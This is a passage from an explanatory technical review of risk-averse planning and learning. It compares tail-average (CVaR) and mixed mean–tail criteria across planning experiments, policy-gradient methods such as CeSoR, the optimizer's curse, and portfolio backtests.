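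At w = 1 the robot takes the short cut across the red cells. At w = 0, where the planner puts no weight on the mean, the route depends on whether the planner measures regret or return, even with the same data and the same q. Regret is how much worse the robot does than the demonstrator under each set of costs. If the planner measures regret, the robot avoids red altogether, because the demonstrator never stepped on red and crossing it would produce high regret under costs that make red terrible. If the planner measures the return itself, the robot still crosses one red cell, because white cells may also have high costs, which makes a long detour over them risky too.

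The experiment also included two older methods of learning from demonstrations: LPAL, which plans for the worst possible costs, and one that ignores risk. BROIL, using the regret measure, beat both on the mean and on the tail average, so caution did not require LPAL's low average. LPAL ignores how likely each set of costs is, even when the demonstration contradicts that set. It also tries to copy how often the demonstrator visited each colour, which leads to a policy so random that the robot does not always reach the exit quickly. The comparison is evidence against LPAL's form of caution, but it does not show whether a plan that considers only the tail would also give up too much average return.

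Brown and colleagues designed the grid to show the benefits of their method, and they kept both problems simple so that readers could interpret the policies. Such problems can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs, or how much average return is at stake in a real factory.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Adding the mean can also complicate planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In an example by Xu and Mannor, the best mixed policy must depend on what happened earlier in the run. Each run begins on an upper or a lower branch, with equal probability. The upper branch ends with a reward of 10 in the nominal model but leads to a junction in the worst model. The lower branch always leads to the junction. There the planner can take a safe action, which earns 5, or a risky one, which earns 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst.

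With w = 0.5, the risky action on the lower branch scores 6, the average of 8 and 4, and beats the safe action's 5. On the upper branch, a run can reach the junction only if the nominal model is wrong. The nominal part of the score is therefore 10 whichever action the policy takes there, so only the worst case affects the choice, and the safe action is better. The best policy takes the safe action after the upper branch and the risky action after the lower one, even though the junction is the same state.

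| Policy at the junction | Nominal | Worst case | Mixed, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Depends on the branch | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

A planner limited to policies without memory would choose the risky action every time, but the policy with memory has the same nominal return and a better worst case. In this example, memory is unnecessary at w = 1, where the risky action is best on either branch, and at w = 0, where the safe action is. The need for memory comes from averaging over two models, because the branch a run has taken affects how much each model matters from then on. Xu and Mannor conclude that the mixed problem is in general intractable when transitions are uncertain, so someone who adds the mean to avoid a crude worst-case approximation may have to accept a different approximation.

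Lobo and colleagues faced this difficulty in their pest-control experiment. A farmer observes the pest population, which has 51 levels, and chooses among five actions that correspond to increasingly potent pesticides. The planner sees 300 transitions from a single run, fits a model of population growth, and draws 100 plausible versions of it. Finding the best mixed policy for such a list of models is NP-hard. They used mixed-integer programming to find the best policy that assigns one fixed action to each population level. For larger problems, they used a faster approximation based on a robust MDP.

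They set q = 0.3 and w = 0.5, so each of the 30 worst models counts a little over four times as much as each of the others. They compared the resulting plan with a nominal plan, which is optimal for the average model, and a plan that targets the percentile through a credible region. The nominal plan had the highest mean, but also a substantial probability of losing more than $5,000. The percentile-targeting plan reduced that risk but also lowered the mean, and it still left a fat tail of large losses. Over a range of weights, the mixed plans offered better combinations of mean and tail average than the percentile methods, even after the researchers made those methods less cautious by shrinking their uncertainty sets.

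The mixed plan differs from the percentile-targeting plan in three ways: its objective includes the mean, it uses a tail average instead of a percentile, and it comes from an exact search over fixed policies rather than a rectangular approximation. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Since Lobo, Zick and colleagues got much better 5th percentiles on their own pest-control problems just by replacing the credible region, the approximation may well explain much of the difference here too.

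Lobo and colleagues ran two additional tests, with similar results. In the first, an inventory problem with q = 0.2, a shop learns about demand from 50 observations. The credible-region plan did very badly. But Russel and Petrik's method, which resizes its uncertainty sets, had about the same mean performance as the mixed plans, even though it also targets the percentile and gives the mean no explicit weight. In the second test, a swimmer in a river with 20 positions tries to move upstream after only 15 observations, and the plans ranked in a similar order. In these problems, a plan that targeted only the downside did not have to sacrifice the mean, provided the planner approximated the target well.

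### Models the planner has not seen

The pest-control experiment used the same 100 models to compute the plans and to evaluate them. The data came from a population with logistic growth, which slows as the population becomes large, but the planner fitted an exponential model. All 100 models may therefore have been wrong in the same way, and the evaluation could not have revealed it.

A test on a simulated cancer patient was stricter. Each month, the planner uses four numbers that describe the tumour to decide whether to give chemotherapy. Lobo and colleagues fitted a model to 600 observations from 20 simulated patients and drew separate sets of plausible models for planning and for testing. They used q = 0.1 and mean weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

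On the planning models, raising the weight w improved the mean and lowering it improved the tail average, as intended. This pattern did not quite hold on the test models. The researchers attribute the difference to generalisation error and leave it for future work. Small samples may also have contributed. The main text reports 100 planning models and 50 test models, while the appendix reverses the numbers. Either way, the worst tenth of the test set contains only five or ten models, so one or two unusual draws can shift the tail average noticeably.

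The river problem, which also used separate test models, had a similar irregularity. The plan with w = 0.25 had the best tail average, although the plan with w = 0 is supposed to maximise it. Including the mean may have helped, or the result could be due to the robust MDP approximation or chance.

In the cancer test, the planner also scored higher than two learning programs, one that optimized only the mean across models and one that optimized only the worst model. It did so with "appropriately chosen" weights, but a doctor would have to choose the weight before seeing results on new patients. The two programs also used neural networks and a different training procedure, so their lower scores are weak evidence against using the mean or the worst model alone.

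### Known models and bad luck

In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) assumed that the model is correct and that uncertainty comes only from chance. They asked how much of the mean return lost to risk aversion a planner can recover without lowering the tail average. Their two-stage method first finds a plan with the best tail average, then improves the mean while keeping the tail average unchanged.

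The room for improvement comes from an oddity in a common method for computing tail averages, which Chow and colleagues published in 2015. Their planner plays against the adversary behind the tail average, treats the limit of 1/q as the adversary's budget, and tracks how much remains. The adversary concentrates on unlucky runs and gives the luckiest ones a probability of zero. Once a run has zero probability, the method gives the adversary an unlimited budget for the rest of it, so after good luck the planner starts to plan for the worst case.

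In one of the test problems, a gambler starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 units in each of ten rounds. A gambler who follows the original method stops betting after winning a jackpot. This caution is useless because the run will not be among the worst fifth even if the gambler loses some of the winnings.

Rigter and colleagues first simulate the tail-optimal plan to estimate its value at risk, here the highest total cost outside the worst runs. Once a run has become lucky enough for the adversary to ignore, they allow any action that satisfies

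cost so far + lowest guaranteed remaining cost after the action ≤ value at risk

Among these actions, the planner picks the ones with the best average return. The gambler who has won a jackpot then keeps betting, but only with money that is safe to lose.

They tested three plans on four problems, with 20,000 simulated runs each. The problems were the betting game, a shop that orders stock for ten periods of fluctuating demand, a submarine that can look for richer treasure farther away but may run out of time, and a car that has to cross Los Angeles. All figures are costs, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the tail-only plan's extra average cost that the second stage removed.

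| Problem | q | Mean-only: average | Mean-only: tail | Tail-only: average | Tail-only: tail | Two-stage: average | Two-stage: tail | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.02 | 235.6 | 416.4 | 286.2 | 386.5 | 250.4 | 386.9 | 71% |
| Inventory | 0.2 | 235.6 | 370.5 | 272.5 | 360.7 | 250.1 | 360.3 | 61% |
| Betting | 0.02 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0% |
| Betting | 0.2 | 58.3 | 97.4 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 91.9 | 30% |
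| Treasure | 0.02 | 315.2 | 575.0 | 402.7 | 502.3 | 352.1 | 503.0 | 58% |
| Treasure | 0.2 | 315.2 | 453.1 | 349.5 | 422.3 | 340.1 | 422.8 | 27% |
| Driving | 0.02 | 120.2 | 316.0 | 167.4 | 210.2 | 164.1 | 211.2 | 7% |
| Driving | 0.2 | 120.2 | 217.9 | 134.1 | 172.1 | 132.8 | 171.6 | 10% |

The shop's profit is 400 minus its cost. At q = 0.02, the mean-only plan earns 164 on average but loses 16 in the worst 2 per cent of runs. The tail-only plan earns 114 on average and about 14 in its worst runs, while the two-stage plan earns 150 on average and 13 in its worst runs. The tail-only plan therefore wasted more than two thirds of the average profit it gave up, since the two-stage plan keeps that profit and does almost as well in its worst runs. Choosing plan C over plan D when their tail averages are equal is the same kind of waste.

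In driving, by contrast, the two-stage plan at q = 0.02 still takes 44 minutes longer on average than the mean-only plan, but it shortens the worst 2 per cent of journeys by an hour and three quarters. Almost all of the extra time comes from the criterion itself. Whether the shorter worst journeys justify it depends on why the passenger is travelling.

In the betting game at q = 0.02, each unit bet gains 0.95 units on average, and the mean-only plan, which ignores risk, finishes with about 42 on average. The tail-only plan never bets and finishes with 5. The mean-only plan has nothing left in the worst 2 per cent of runs, so the tail-only plan gives up 37 units of average return to protect 5. The second stage cannot reduce this loss, because a plan that never bets never gets the wins that would allow it to take more risk. A weighted sum would avoid the loss, since even the mean-only plan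 scores higher than never betting for any w above 0.12. Raising q to 0.2 also helps, even with no weight on the mean, since the two-stage plan then finishes with about 24 on average.

For the other three problems at q = 0.02, the choice is less clear. Compared with the mean-only plan, the two-stage plan lowers the tail cost by 1.9 to 2.4 units for each unit it adds to the average. The mean-only plan scores higher only when w exceeds about two thirds, or 0.7 for driving. Plans between the two probably exist, and a mixed criterion might select them at lower weights, but Rigter and colleagues did not compute them. They preferred the two-stage method because a weighted sum may worsen the tail average to improve the mean.

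### How far to trust the planning results

The tail-only plans in this experiment may not have the best possible tail averages. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method by Chow and colleagues can return a worse policy than the best one, however finely the planner divides up the adversary's budget. In the real problem, the planner commits to a policy and the adversary responds. The method reverses the order and lets the planner choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has divided the budget. Moving second is an advantage, so

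max over π of min over ξ ≤ min over ξ of max over π

where ξ is the adversary's choice. Chow and colleagues assumed that the two sides are equal. When they are not, the planner overestimates its tail average and may choose the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, add that in some problems no single policy that tracks the remaining budget can be optimal for every starting value of q. They recommend computing a separate policy for each level of caution.

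The figures in the table remain valid as measurements. The two-stage plans had lower average costs than the tail-only plans in seven of the eight comparisons, with tail averages equal to within sampling error. But a plan with a better tail average may exist, and its mean could be higher or lower, so the division of the loss into avoidable and unavoidable parts is only approximate. Hau and colleagues point out that planning methods that track the reward accumulated so far do not have this flaw.

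The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers designed the problems. The driving problem uses real data from 263 traffic sensors, but Rigter and colleagues made the slowest freeway journeys more likely to simulate rare traffic jams, which created a trade-off between risk and average time. Rigter (2022) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that the second stage brought no improvement for some other pairs of starting points and destinations. A planner cannot predict from four problems whether a new one will resemble the inventory problem or the drive across Los Angeles.

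Computing time also limits the approach. The first stage took about 1.7 to 5.5 hours, whereas the mean-only plan for the betting game took 35 seconds. The second stage added 5 to 31 per cent in three problems and raised the total for the inventory problem to 13.5 hours. The guarantee that the tail average stays the same depends on an exact solution that covers every state, and Rigter sees no clear way to preserve it with sampling or reinforcement learning. For larger problems, he suggests a weighted combination of the tail average and the mean may be more sensible.

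## Experiments with learning systems

Exact planning needs a model of the problem, and the problem has to be small enough to solve. When either condition fails, a program can still learn a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, but it may not find the policy that is best under its own criterion.

### Learning from the worst runs

Most of the programs in these experiments use policy gradients. The policy contains adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, which determine the probability of each action in each state. The program carries out a batch of N runs and records the return Rᵢ of each one. It also calculates gᵢ, the direction in which to move the adjustable numbers to make the actions of run i more likely. To raise the mean, it then moves them in the direction

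(1/N) · Σ (Rᵢ − b) · gᵢ

where b is a reference level such as the batch average. Actions from runs that did better than b become more likely, and actions from runs that did worse become less likely.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted this method to the tail average in 2015. Let v be the cut-off, the return at the boundary of the worst fraction q of the batch. The direction becomes

(1/(qN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − v) · gᵢ, summed only over runs with Rᵢ ≤ v

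At q = 0.05, the program learns from only about five runs in a batch of 100 and discards the other 95. The run exactly at the cut-off contributes nothing because its factor is zero. Since no factor is ever positive, the program can only make the actions of its worst runs less likely, and it never directly reinforces a success.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much this wastes. If a program could draw its runs directly from the worst fraction q, using an accurate cut-off, the variance of its updates would fall by a factor of at least 1/q, or 20 at q = 0.05. Someone with a fast simulator can make up for this waste with more runs, but the paper also describes a second problem that more runs do not solve.

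### Blindness to success

The main example is a maze on an eight-by-eight grid. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a maximum of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of runs and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. Crossing loses 6.4 points on average, which is less than the extra steps on the long route lose, so the short route has the better mean. But the penalties follow an exponential distribution, and the worst 5 per cent of crossings lose about 76 points on average, so the long route is much better at q = 0.05.

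The tail-only program learned neither route. Early in training, when its actions were largely random, about 70 per cent of its runs reached the target by the short route and about 10 per cent by the long one. Its worst runs were those that met the guard, so it learned to avoid the short route, and the share of runs on the long route rose to as much as half. These long-route runs were never among the worst 5 per cent, so they did not contribute to any update. After about ten updates, the worst runs in most batches had reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these returned exactly −32. The cut-off v was then also −32, so every factor Rᵢ − v was zero and the program had nothing to learn from.

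Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. It arises when a policy has a tail barrier, meaning that the lowest share β of its returns are all identical. If β is larger than q, learning stops unless some batch happens to contain so few of these identical returns that the cut-off lands above them. They prove that the probability of getting even one such batch in n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − q)²)

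With β = 0.25, q = 0.05 and 400 runs per batch, the probability is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches make the problem worse because they are more likely to be representative. In the maze, β reached 0.9.

Improving outcomes outside the worst fraction q does not change the tail average, which is also why Plans C and D tied. A planner that compared all policies would still choose the long route, whose tail average is far above −32. A program that changes its policy in small steps finds no improvement, because every nearby policy has the same score.

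### How much of the loss comes from training

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, changes training in two ways but keeps the same final objective. It starts with q = 1, where the tail average equals the mean, and lowers q to its target over the first 80 per cent of training, so good runs count early on. It also makes the simulator produce more difficult conditions, which in the maze means a guard who appears more often and charges more. To correct for this, it weights each run to reflect how likely its conditions would have been in the original maze.

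The program needed both changes. With the adjusted simulator alone, it still did not learn from successful runs. It learned from runs on the long route when given only the gradual schedule, but it favoured the short route while q was high and had stopped taking the long one by the time q was low. Starting from a policy that already maximised the mean also led to the short route.

The results for the maze include a second family of programs, which estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action.

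| Program | Objective | Mean | Tail average, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Mean | 4 | −63 |
| Policy gradient | Tail average | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Tail average | 2 | −7 |
| Distribution-based | Mean | 3 | −73 |
| Distribution-based | Tail average | −32 | −32 |

The policy gradient program that optimises only the tail average has a mean return 36 points below that of the program that optimises only the mean. CeSoR optimises the same tail average and loses only 2 points. A policy with a better tail average than CeSoR's might have a lower mean. But a policy's mean can't be below its tail average, and CeSoR's tail average is −7, so the policy with the best tail average must have a mean of at least −7, apart from sampling error. That is 25 points above the mean of the ordinary tail-only program. So at least 25 of the 36 lost points are due to training, and at most 11 are due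 to optimising the tail average.

In this maze, CeSoR's policy has the highest weighted sum of mean and tail average at every mean weight w from 0 to about 0.97, so adding the mean to the criterion mostly doesn't change which policy is best. Adding the mean might help a program get past the barrier, but the failure of the gradual schedule suggests that the program could then settle on the short route.

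Greenberg and colleagues ran two further tests, both with q = 0.01. In one, a driving game, a car has to stay close behind an erratic leader for 30 seconds without hitting it. The tail-only program had a worse tail average than the mean-only program. This shows that its training failed, because an exact optimiser of the tail average would do at least as well on that measure as any other program. CeSoR cut the tail cost by 28 per cent compared with the other programs, and it avoided the mean-only program's rare collisions by keeping a larger distance.

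In the other test, a program decides how many servers to run for a website whose demand surges about once every 72 hours. The tail-only program kept eight servers running at all times. The mean-only program normally ran four and CeSoR five, and both added servers during a surge. Compared with the mean-only program, average cost was 7 per cent higher for CeSoR and about 60 per cent higher for the tail-only program. CeSoR's average cost was 33 per cent below the tail-only program's, and its tail cost was 17 per cent lower. This suggests that the tail-only program ran extra servers mostly because it was poorly trained, not because extreme caution required them.

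### Bringing the good runs back

CeSoR works only if the designer can control the program's training conditions. Designers can do this in many simulators but seldom elsewhere, so later researchers looked for ways to use the good runs without that control.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, started from the observation that caution often matters only in a few states. A driver on an empty motorway can usually drive like someone who cares only about the average. Their policy therefore combines a cautious part with a part that maximises the mean:

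π(a|s) = u(s) · π_cautious(a|s) + (1 − u(s)) · π_mean(a|s)

The mean-maximising policy can learn from every stored run. The cautious policy and the share u(s) learn from the worst runs. Unlike the mean weight w, u(s) mixes two policies and leaves the pure tail average as the objective for the combined policy.

In a smaller maze, one cell on the short route gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. With ordinary tail-only training, the updates were zero most of the time and the program failed to learn a sensible route. The mixture started with a ready-made policy that maximized the mean return. It needed to change its actions only near the start, because the short and long routes require mostly the same actions after that.

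Luo and colleagues also modified a lunar landing simulation so that landing on the right half of the ground adds a random amount to the reward, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. At q = 0.1, the mixture had a similar average return to a mean-only program and landed on the left more often. They added similar noise to three robot-control tasks. With tail-only training, the program learned to balance a pendulum and keep it away from the noisy region, but a two-legged and a four-legged robot stayed close to where they started. With the mixture, both robots learned to walk away from the noisy region.

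Because the added noise averages zero, avoiding it should reduce average return little or not at all. If a tail-only program performs badly on average in these tasks, its training is therefore the cause. For the same reason, these tasks cannot be used to measure how much the tail criterion would reduce average return where safer choices have much lower averages.

In the lunar landing task, the mixture did worse when its mean-maximising part was trained in advance than when that part learned alongside the rest of the policy. Luo and colleagues suspect that the advance training concentrated on the routes with the best mean return and left the program with poor estimates along the cautious routes. They did not test the mixture on problems where caution matters in most states.

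The quantile gradients in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* bring good runs back in a different way. The tail average is the average of all the percentiles below q, so the objective

(1 − ω) · CVaR(q) + ω · (average of VaR(β) for β between 0 and q)

has the same value whatever ω is. The weight ω affects only how the program estimates its updates. Percentiles allow a backward calculation that can learn from every step of every run. The program keeps track of how much more return it needs to reach its chosen percentile. After a good reward it needs less, so it looks up a lower percentile for the next state.

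The experiments used 20 runs per update and ten repetitions. In the small maze at q = 0.1, tail-only training failed again, while the new method settled quickly on the long route. On the lunar landing task at q = 0.2, the new method was the only one that landed on the left close to 100 per cent of the time, and it had the best tail average. On the pendulum task, ordinary tail-only training was cautious but learned slowly, while the new method was cautious and achieved a high return. In the landing and pendulum tasks, ω dropped to zero partway through training, so the programs finished with the ordinary tail-average updates. It is still unknown whether the percentile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

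### Rewarding progress towards a target

Another group of methods uses the formula for the tail average, which takes a target b and subtracts the average shortfall below b, divided by q. For a fixed b, the best policy is the one with the smallest average shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a planner can find this policy by including the amount still needed to reach b in the description of the state. But in their version the program receives a reward only at the end of a run, so it gets no feedback during the run about which actions helped.

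Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, show that this can defeat the calculation completely when runs have no end. Unless the planner restricts the calculation to a special class of value functions, it converges to a value of zero for every state, which contains no information about what to do. Their solution is to spread the reward over the run:

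reward for a step = shortfall before the step − shortfall after it

Suppose the target is 10 and a run earns 4 in each of three steps, without discounting. The shortfall goes from 10 to 6, then 2, then 0, so the program receives 4, 4 and 2. These rewards always add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

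The last 2 points above the target earn nothing, as the tail average requires. But the successful run still earns 10 points, and the program can learn from it. Training with a criterion that gives no extra credit for exceeding the target therefore does not require discarding successful runs.

Without discounting, these rewards match those of return capping, which Mead and colleagues published in 2025. That method counts the reward in each run only up to a cap, and the user must supply the right cap in advance. In the small-maze experiment with quantile gradients, return capping learned to earn high returns but did not settle on the long route in every repetition. Muni and colleagues allow for discounting and calculate the best policy for every target at once, so one calculation covers every value of q. They divide the possible shortfalls into a grid, which makes the answer approximate, and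 they prove limits on the error.

### Whole runs and single steps

Many risk-averse programs apply the tail average separately at every step, because this is easy to add to existing software. Caution can then compound, as in the earlier three-step example. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, tested the effect in a trading simulation, where a program tries to profit by buying and selling an asset whose price fluctuates around a long-run average. The program pays transaction costs and a penalty for anything it still holds at the end.

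One experiment compared a program that applied the tail average to the whole run with one that applied it at every step, both with q = 0.2 and no weight on the mean (w = 0). Over 10,000 simulated price paths, the two had similar tail averages, but the whole-run program had a higher mean. For a trader worried about the worst fifth of complete runs, the stepwise program reduced average profit without improving protection. Correcting the stepwise approximation recovered that profit without putting any weight on the mean.

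Some of the difference between the two programs' results may come from their underlying learning methods. The stepwise program came from a family of methods that choose actions partly at random, whereas the whole-run program used a fixed action in each situation. Moghimi and Ku note that random actions can harm a cautious policy.

They also use "blindness to success" to mean that the tail average itself ignores the upside. This drawback would remain even if training were perfect, unlike the failure in the guarded maze, so anyone who objects to it has to change the criterion.

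Moghimi and Ku's method can handle such a change because it works for any spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the percentiles of the return in which higher percentiles never get more weight than lower ones. The tail average and the mixed criterion are both spectral risk measures. For the mixed criterion, the program first estimates the distribution of its returns to locate the cut-off v. It then trains to maximise the average of an adjusted return, in which each point below v counts more than each point above it. The program repeats these two steps, and in theory the score never falls from one round to the next.

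The adjusted return is flat above v when w = 0 but rises everywhere when w is positive, so a better result in any run then improves the score. This is a practical reason to include the mean during training, even if the final policy will be judged only by its tail average. Including the mean doesn't guarantee that the program will find the best policy, as the attempts to start from the mean in the guarded maze showed.

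### Learning under an uncertain reward

In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), Javed, Brown and colleagues trained programs directly on the mixed criterion. Their method, PG-BROIL, extends the linear program BROIL to problems where states and actions are continuous and the effects of actions are unknown. As in BROIL, the uncertainty is about the reward function.

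The program keeps a list of plausible reward functions, each with a probability. It scores every run in a batch under every reward function, then averages over the runs to estimate the policy's expected return under each function. Then it calculates an ordinary policy gradient for each function and adds the gradients together, using the same weights that the mixed criterion gave to outcomes.

Applying these weights to reward functions lets the program use every run in training, including the successful ones, even when it puts no weight on the mean. With 100 equally likely reward functions, q = 0.05 and w = 0, only about five functions affect the update, but the gradient for each of them uses the whole batch. The program needs more computation than ordinary training because it has to score each run many times, but it doesn't need more runs.

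Javed and colleagues first gave the program a known distribution over reward functions and found that changing w produced policies ranging from mean-maximising to strongly cautious. They then had it infer the distribution from people's preferences between demonstrations. When the demonstrations were few and ambiguous, PG-BROIL performed significantly better than leading imitation-learning methods, which tended to overfit to a single reward function. This is evidence against acting on one best guess about the reward. A purely cautious policy would also have taken the other possible reward functions into account, so the result does not show that such a policy gives up too much average return.

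## Limited data: when caution raises the average

A planner that knows the true model and exactly maximises expected return never earns less on average than a cautious planner. With limited data, as in the pest-control and cancer experiments, a planner can only maximise an estimate of expected return, and acting on a bad estimate can lower the average return more than caution would. Problems like these are the best evidence against a general claim that caution lowers average return.

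### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three plans all have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each one with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is usually too high and averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

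The disappointment shrinks when the plans' true values differ. The figures below are for three plans with evenly spaced true values and the same errors as before. They come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made most of the original disappointment figures too low.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best plan |
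|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The highest estimate becomes more inflated as the number of options grows. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard deviations too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias for any decision that minimises average cost on a sample of data, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

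Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an overestimate does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. When all three plans are worth 0, the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 but loses nothing by the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best treatment in an experiment, distinguishes two gaps: how far the winning estimate exceeds the winner's true value, and how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the average return lost by choosing wrongly. Caution can improve the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. If all are equally unreliable and nothing else is known about the options, subtracting the same safety margin from each estimate does not change their ranking.

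### When a safety margin pays

A firm has a familiar plan worth exactly 55 and ten untested ones. The true values of the untested plans average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The firm's estimates of them contain errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 82, so a firm that does not adjust its estimates almost always picks an untested plan, which is worth about 52 on average. A cautious firm that subtracts two standard errors, or 40, from each of the ten estimates keeps the familiar plan about 86 per cent of the time. It earns 54.7 on average, almost 3 more than the firm that makes no adjustment.

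Now suppose the true values of the untested plans have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, while the errors and the safety margin stay the same. A high estimate is then much more likely to reflect a good plan. The firm that takes its estimates at face value earns about 72 on average and the cautious firm about 66, so caution now lowers the average by 6.

Whether caution raises or lowers the average return therefore depends on how large the errors in the estimated means are compared with the real differences between the options. More data shrink the errors and weaken the case for caution. The answer also depends on whether returns are calculated from the assumed model or the true one. The firm that takes its estimates at face value always picks the option with the highest estimate, so caution can come out ahead only when judged by the true values.

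Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates. A Bayesian analyst pulls each one towards what was known beforehand:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + k · (estimate − prior mean), with k = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the first case k is about 0.06, which turns an estimate of 82 into 52, so the firm keeps the familiar plan and earns 55. In the second case k is 0.5, and the firm nearly always picks the best-looking untested plan and earns about 72. In both cases it earns at least as much as either of the other two firms, although it is not averse to risk. The safety margin helped in the first case because it was a rough substitute for this correction.

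Lobo and colleagues prove a version of this for Markov decision processes. They define the surprise after a decision as the true return of the chosen policy minus the return the planner predicted. If the planner maximises the mean across models drawn from the posterior (w = 1), the expected surprise is zero, and with any smaller w it is zero or positive. Given the data, the true model is a draw from the posterior, so a policy's average true return equals its mean return across the posterior, which is the prediction at w = 1. A lower w makes the prediction more pessimistic, so the true return tends to exceed it.

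A policy whose return exceeds its estimate does not necessarily have a higher return than other policies. If the prior is correct and the planner solves the problem exactly, no policy has a higher expected true return than the one chosen at w = 1. Caution can therefore raise the average return only when the prior is wrong or the planner's solution is inexact.

Lobo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small problem that had 5 states and 3 actions. They drew its transition probabilities from a uniform prior and generated 100 observations with a random policy, an average of fewer than seven for each combination of state and action. A planner that treated the observed frequencies as the truth consistently earned significantly less than predicted. Planning for the average of the plausible models reduced this gap only slightly, because a policy's return in the average model generally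 differs from its average return across the models. Planning for the average return across the models removed the gap. But this planner was given the distribution that the problem was drawn from, which real planners seldom have.

### Portfolios on later market data

Investors have tested this question for decades on real financial data. The standard mean–variance method estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then selects the portfolio with the best trade-off between mean and variance. A minimum-variance portfolio does not use the estimated means, and corresponds to w = 0 with variance as the downside measure.

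Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, argued that estimates of average returns contain so much error that an investor loses little by ignoring them. They also explained why a ban on short selling (betting against assets) can reduce the risk of an estimated portfolio even when the ban is wrong in theory. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models on seven datasets, and none consistently beat splitting the money equally. They calculated that the mean–variance method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

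A two-asset example illustrates why. Suppose the assets are independent and beat cash by an average of 0.8 and 0.6 per cent a month, each with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. After 60 months, the difference between their sample averages has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, more than four times the true difference, and the worse asset has the higher sample average about 41 per cent of the time. An investor who buys only the asset with the higher sample average beats cash by 0.72 per cent a month on average. An equal split beats it by 0.70 per cent, but its standard deviation is 3.5 per cent instead of 5. If the second investor borrows at the cash rate until both portfolios are equally risky, the equal split beats cash by 0.99 per cent.

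Ignoring the estimated means therefore barely lowered the realised mean before borrowing, and raised it at equal risk. Variances are much easier to estimate than means. With 60 months of normally distributed returns, the standard error of a variance is only about 18 per cent of the variance. Daily prices would reduce that error further, but they would hardly improve the estimate of the mean, which depends on where the price started and ended.

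*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats the 2009 comparison with data up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs (the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation). Each portfolio uses either the previous ten years of data or all earlier data, and is always tested on later months.

| Dataset | Mean–variance, ten years | Minimum variance, ten years | Mean–variance, all earlier data | Minimum variance, all earlier data |
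|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| US industries | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Country indexes | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Market and two factor portfolios | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 20 share portfolios and the market | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| The same with three factor portfolios | 0.42 | −0.33 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

With either five or ten years of data, the minimum-variance portfolio did better on four of the six datasets. With all earlier data, it did better on only one, a reversal we would expect from the firm's errors. On the last dataset, it earned less than cash with both the five-year and ten-year windows.

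For the industry portfolios, a mean–variance portfolio fitted with hindsight has a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, but one built from estimates based on the previous ten years, as an investor would have had to build it, has a ratio of 0.06. Those estimates changed so much that the portfolio traded 154 times its own value in an average month, while the minimum-variance portfolio traded about a third of its value. At the assumed cost of 0.5 per cent per trade, the mean–variance portfolio's trading is ruinous. A ban on short selling more than doubled its Sharpe ratio to 0.14, mostly by preventing extreme positions.

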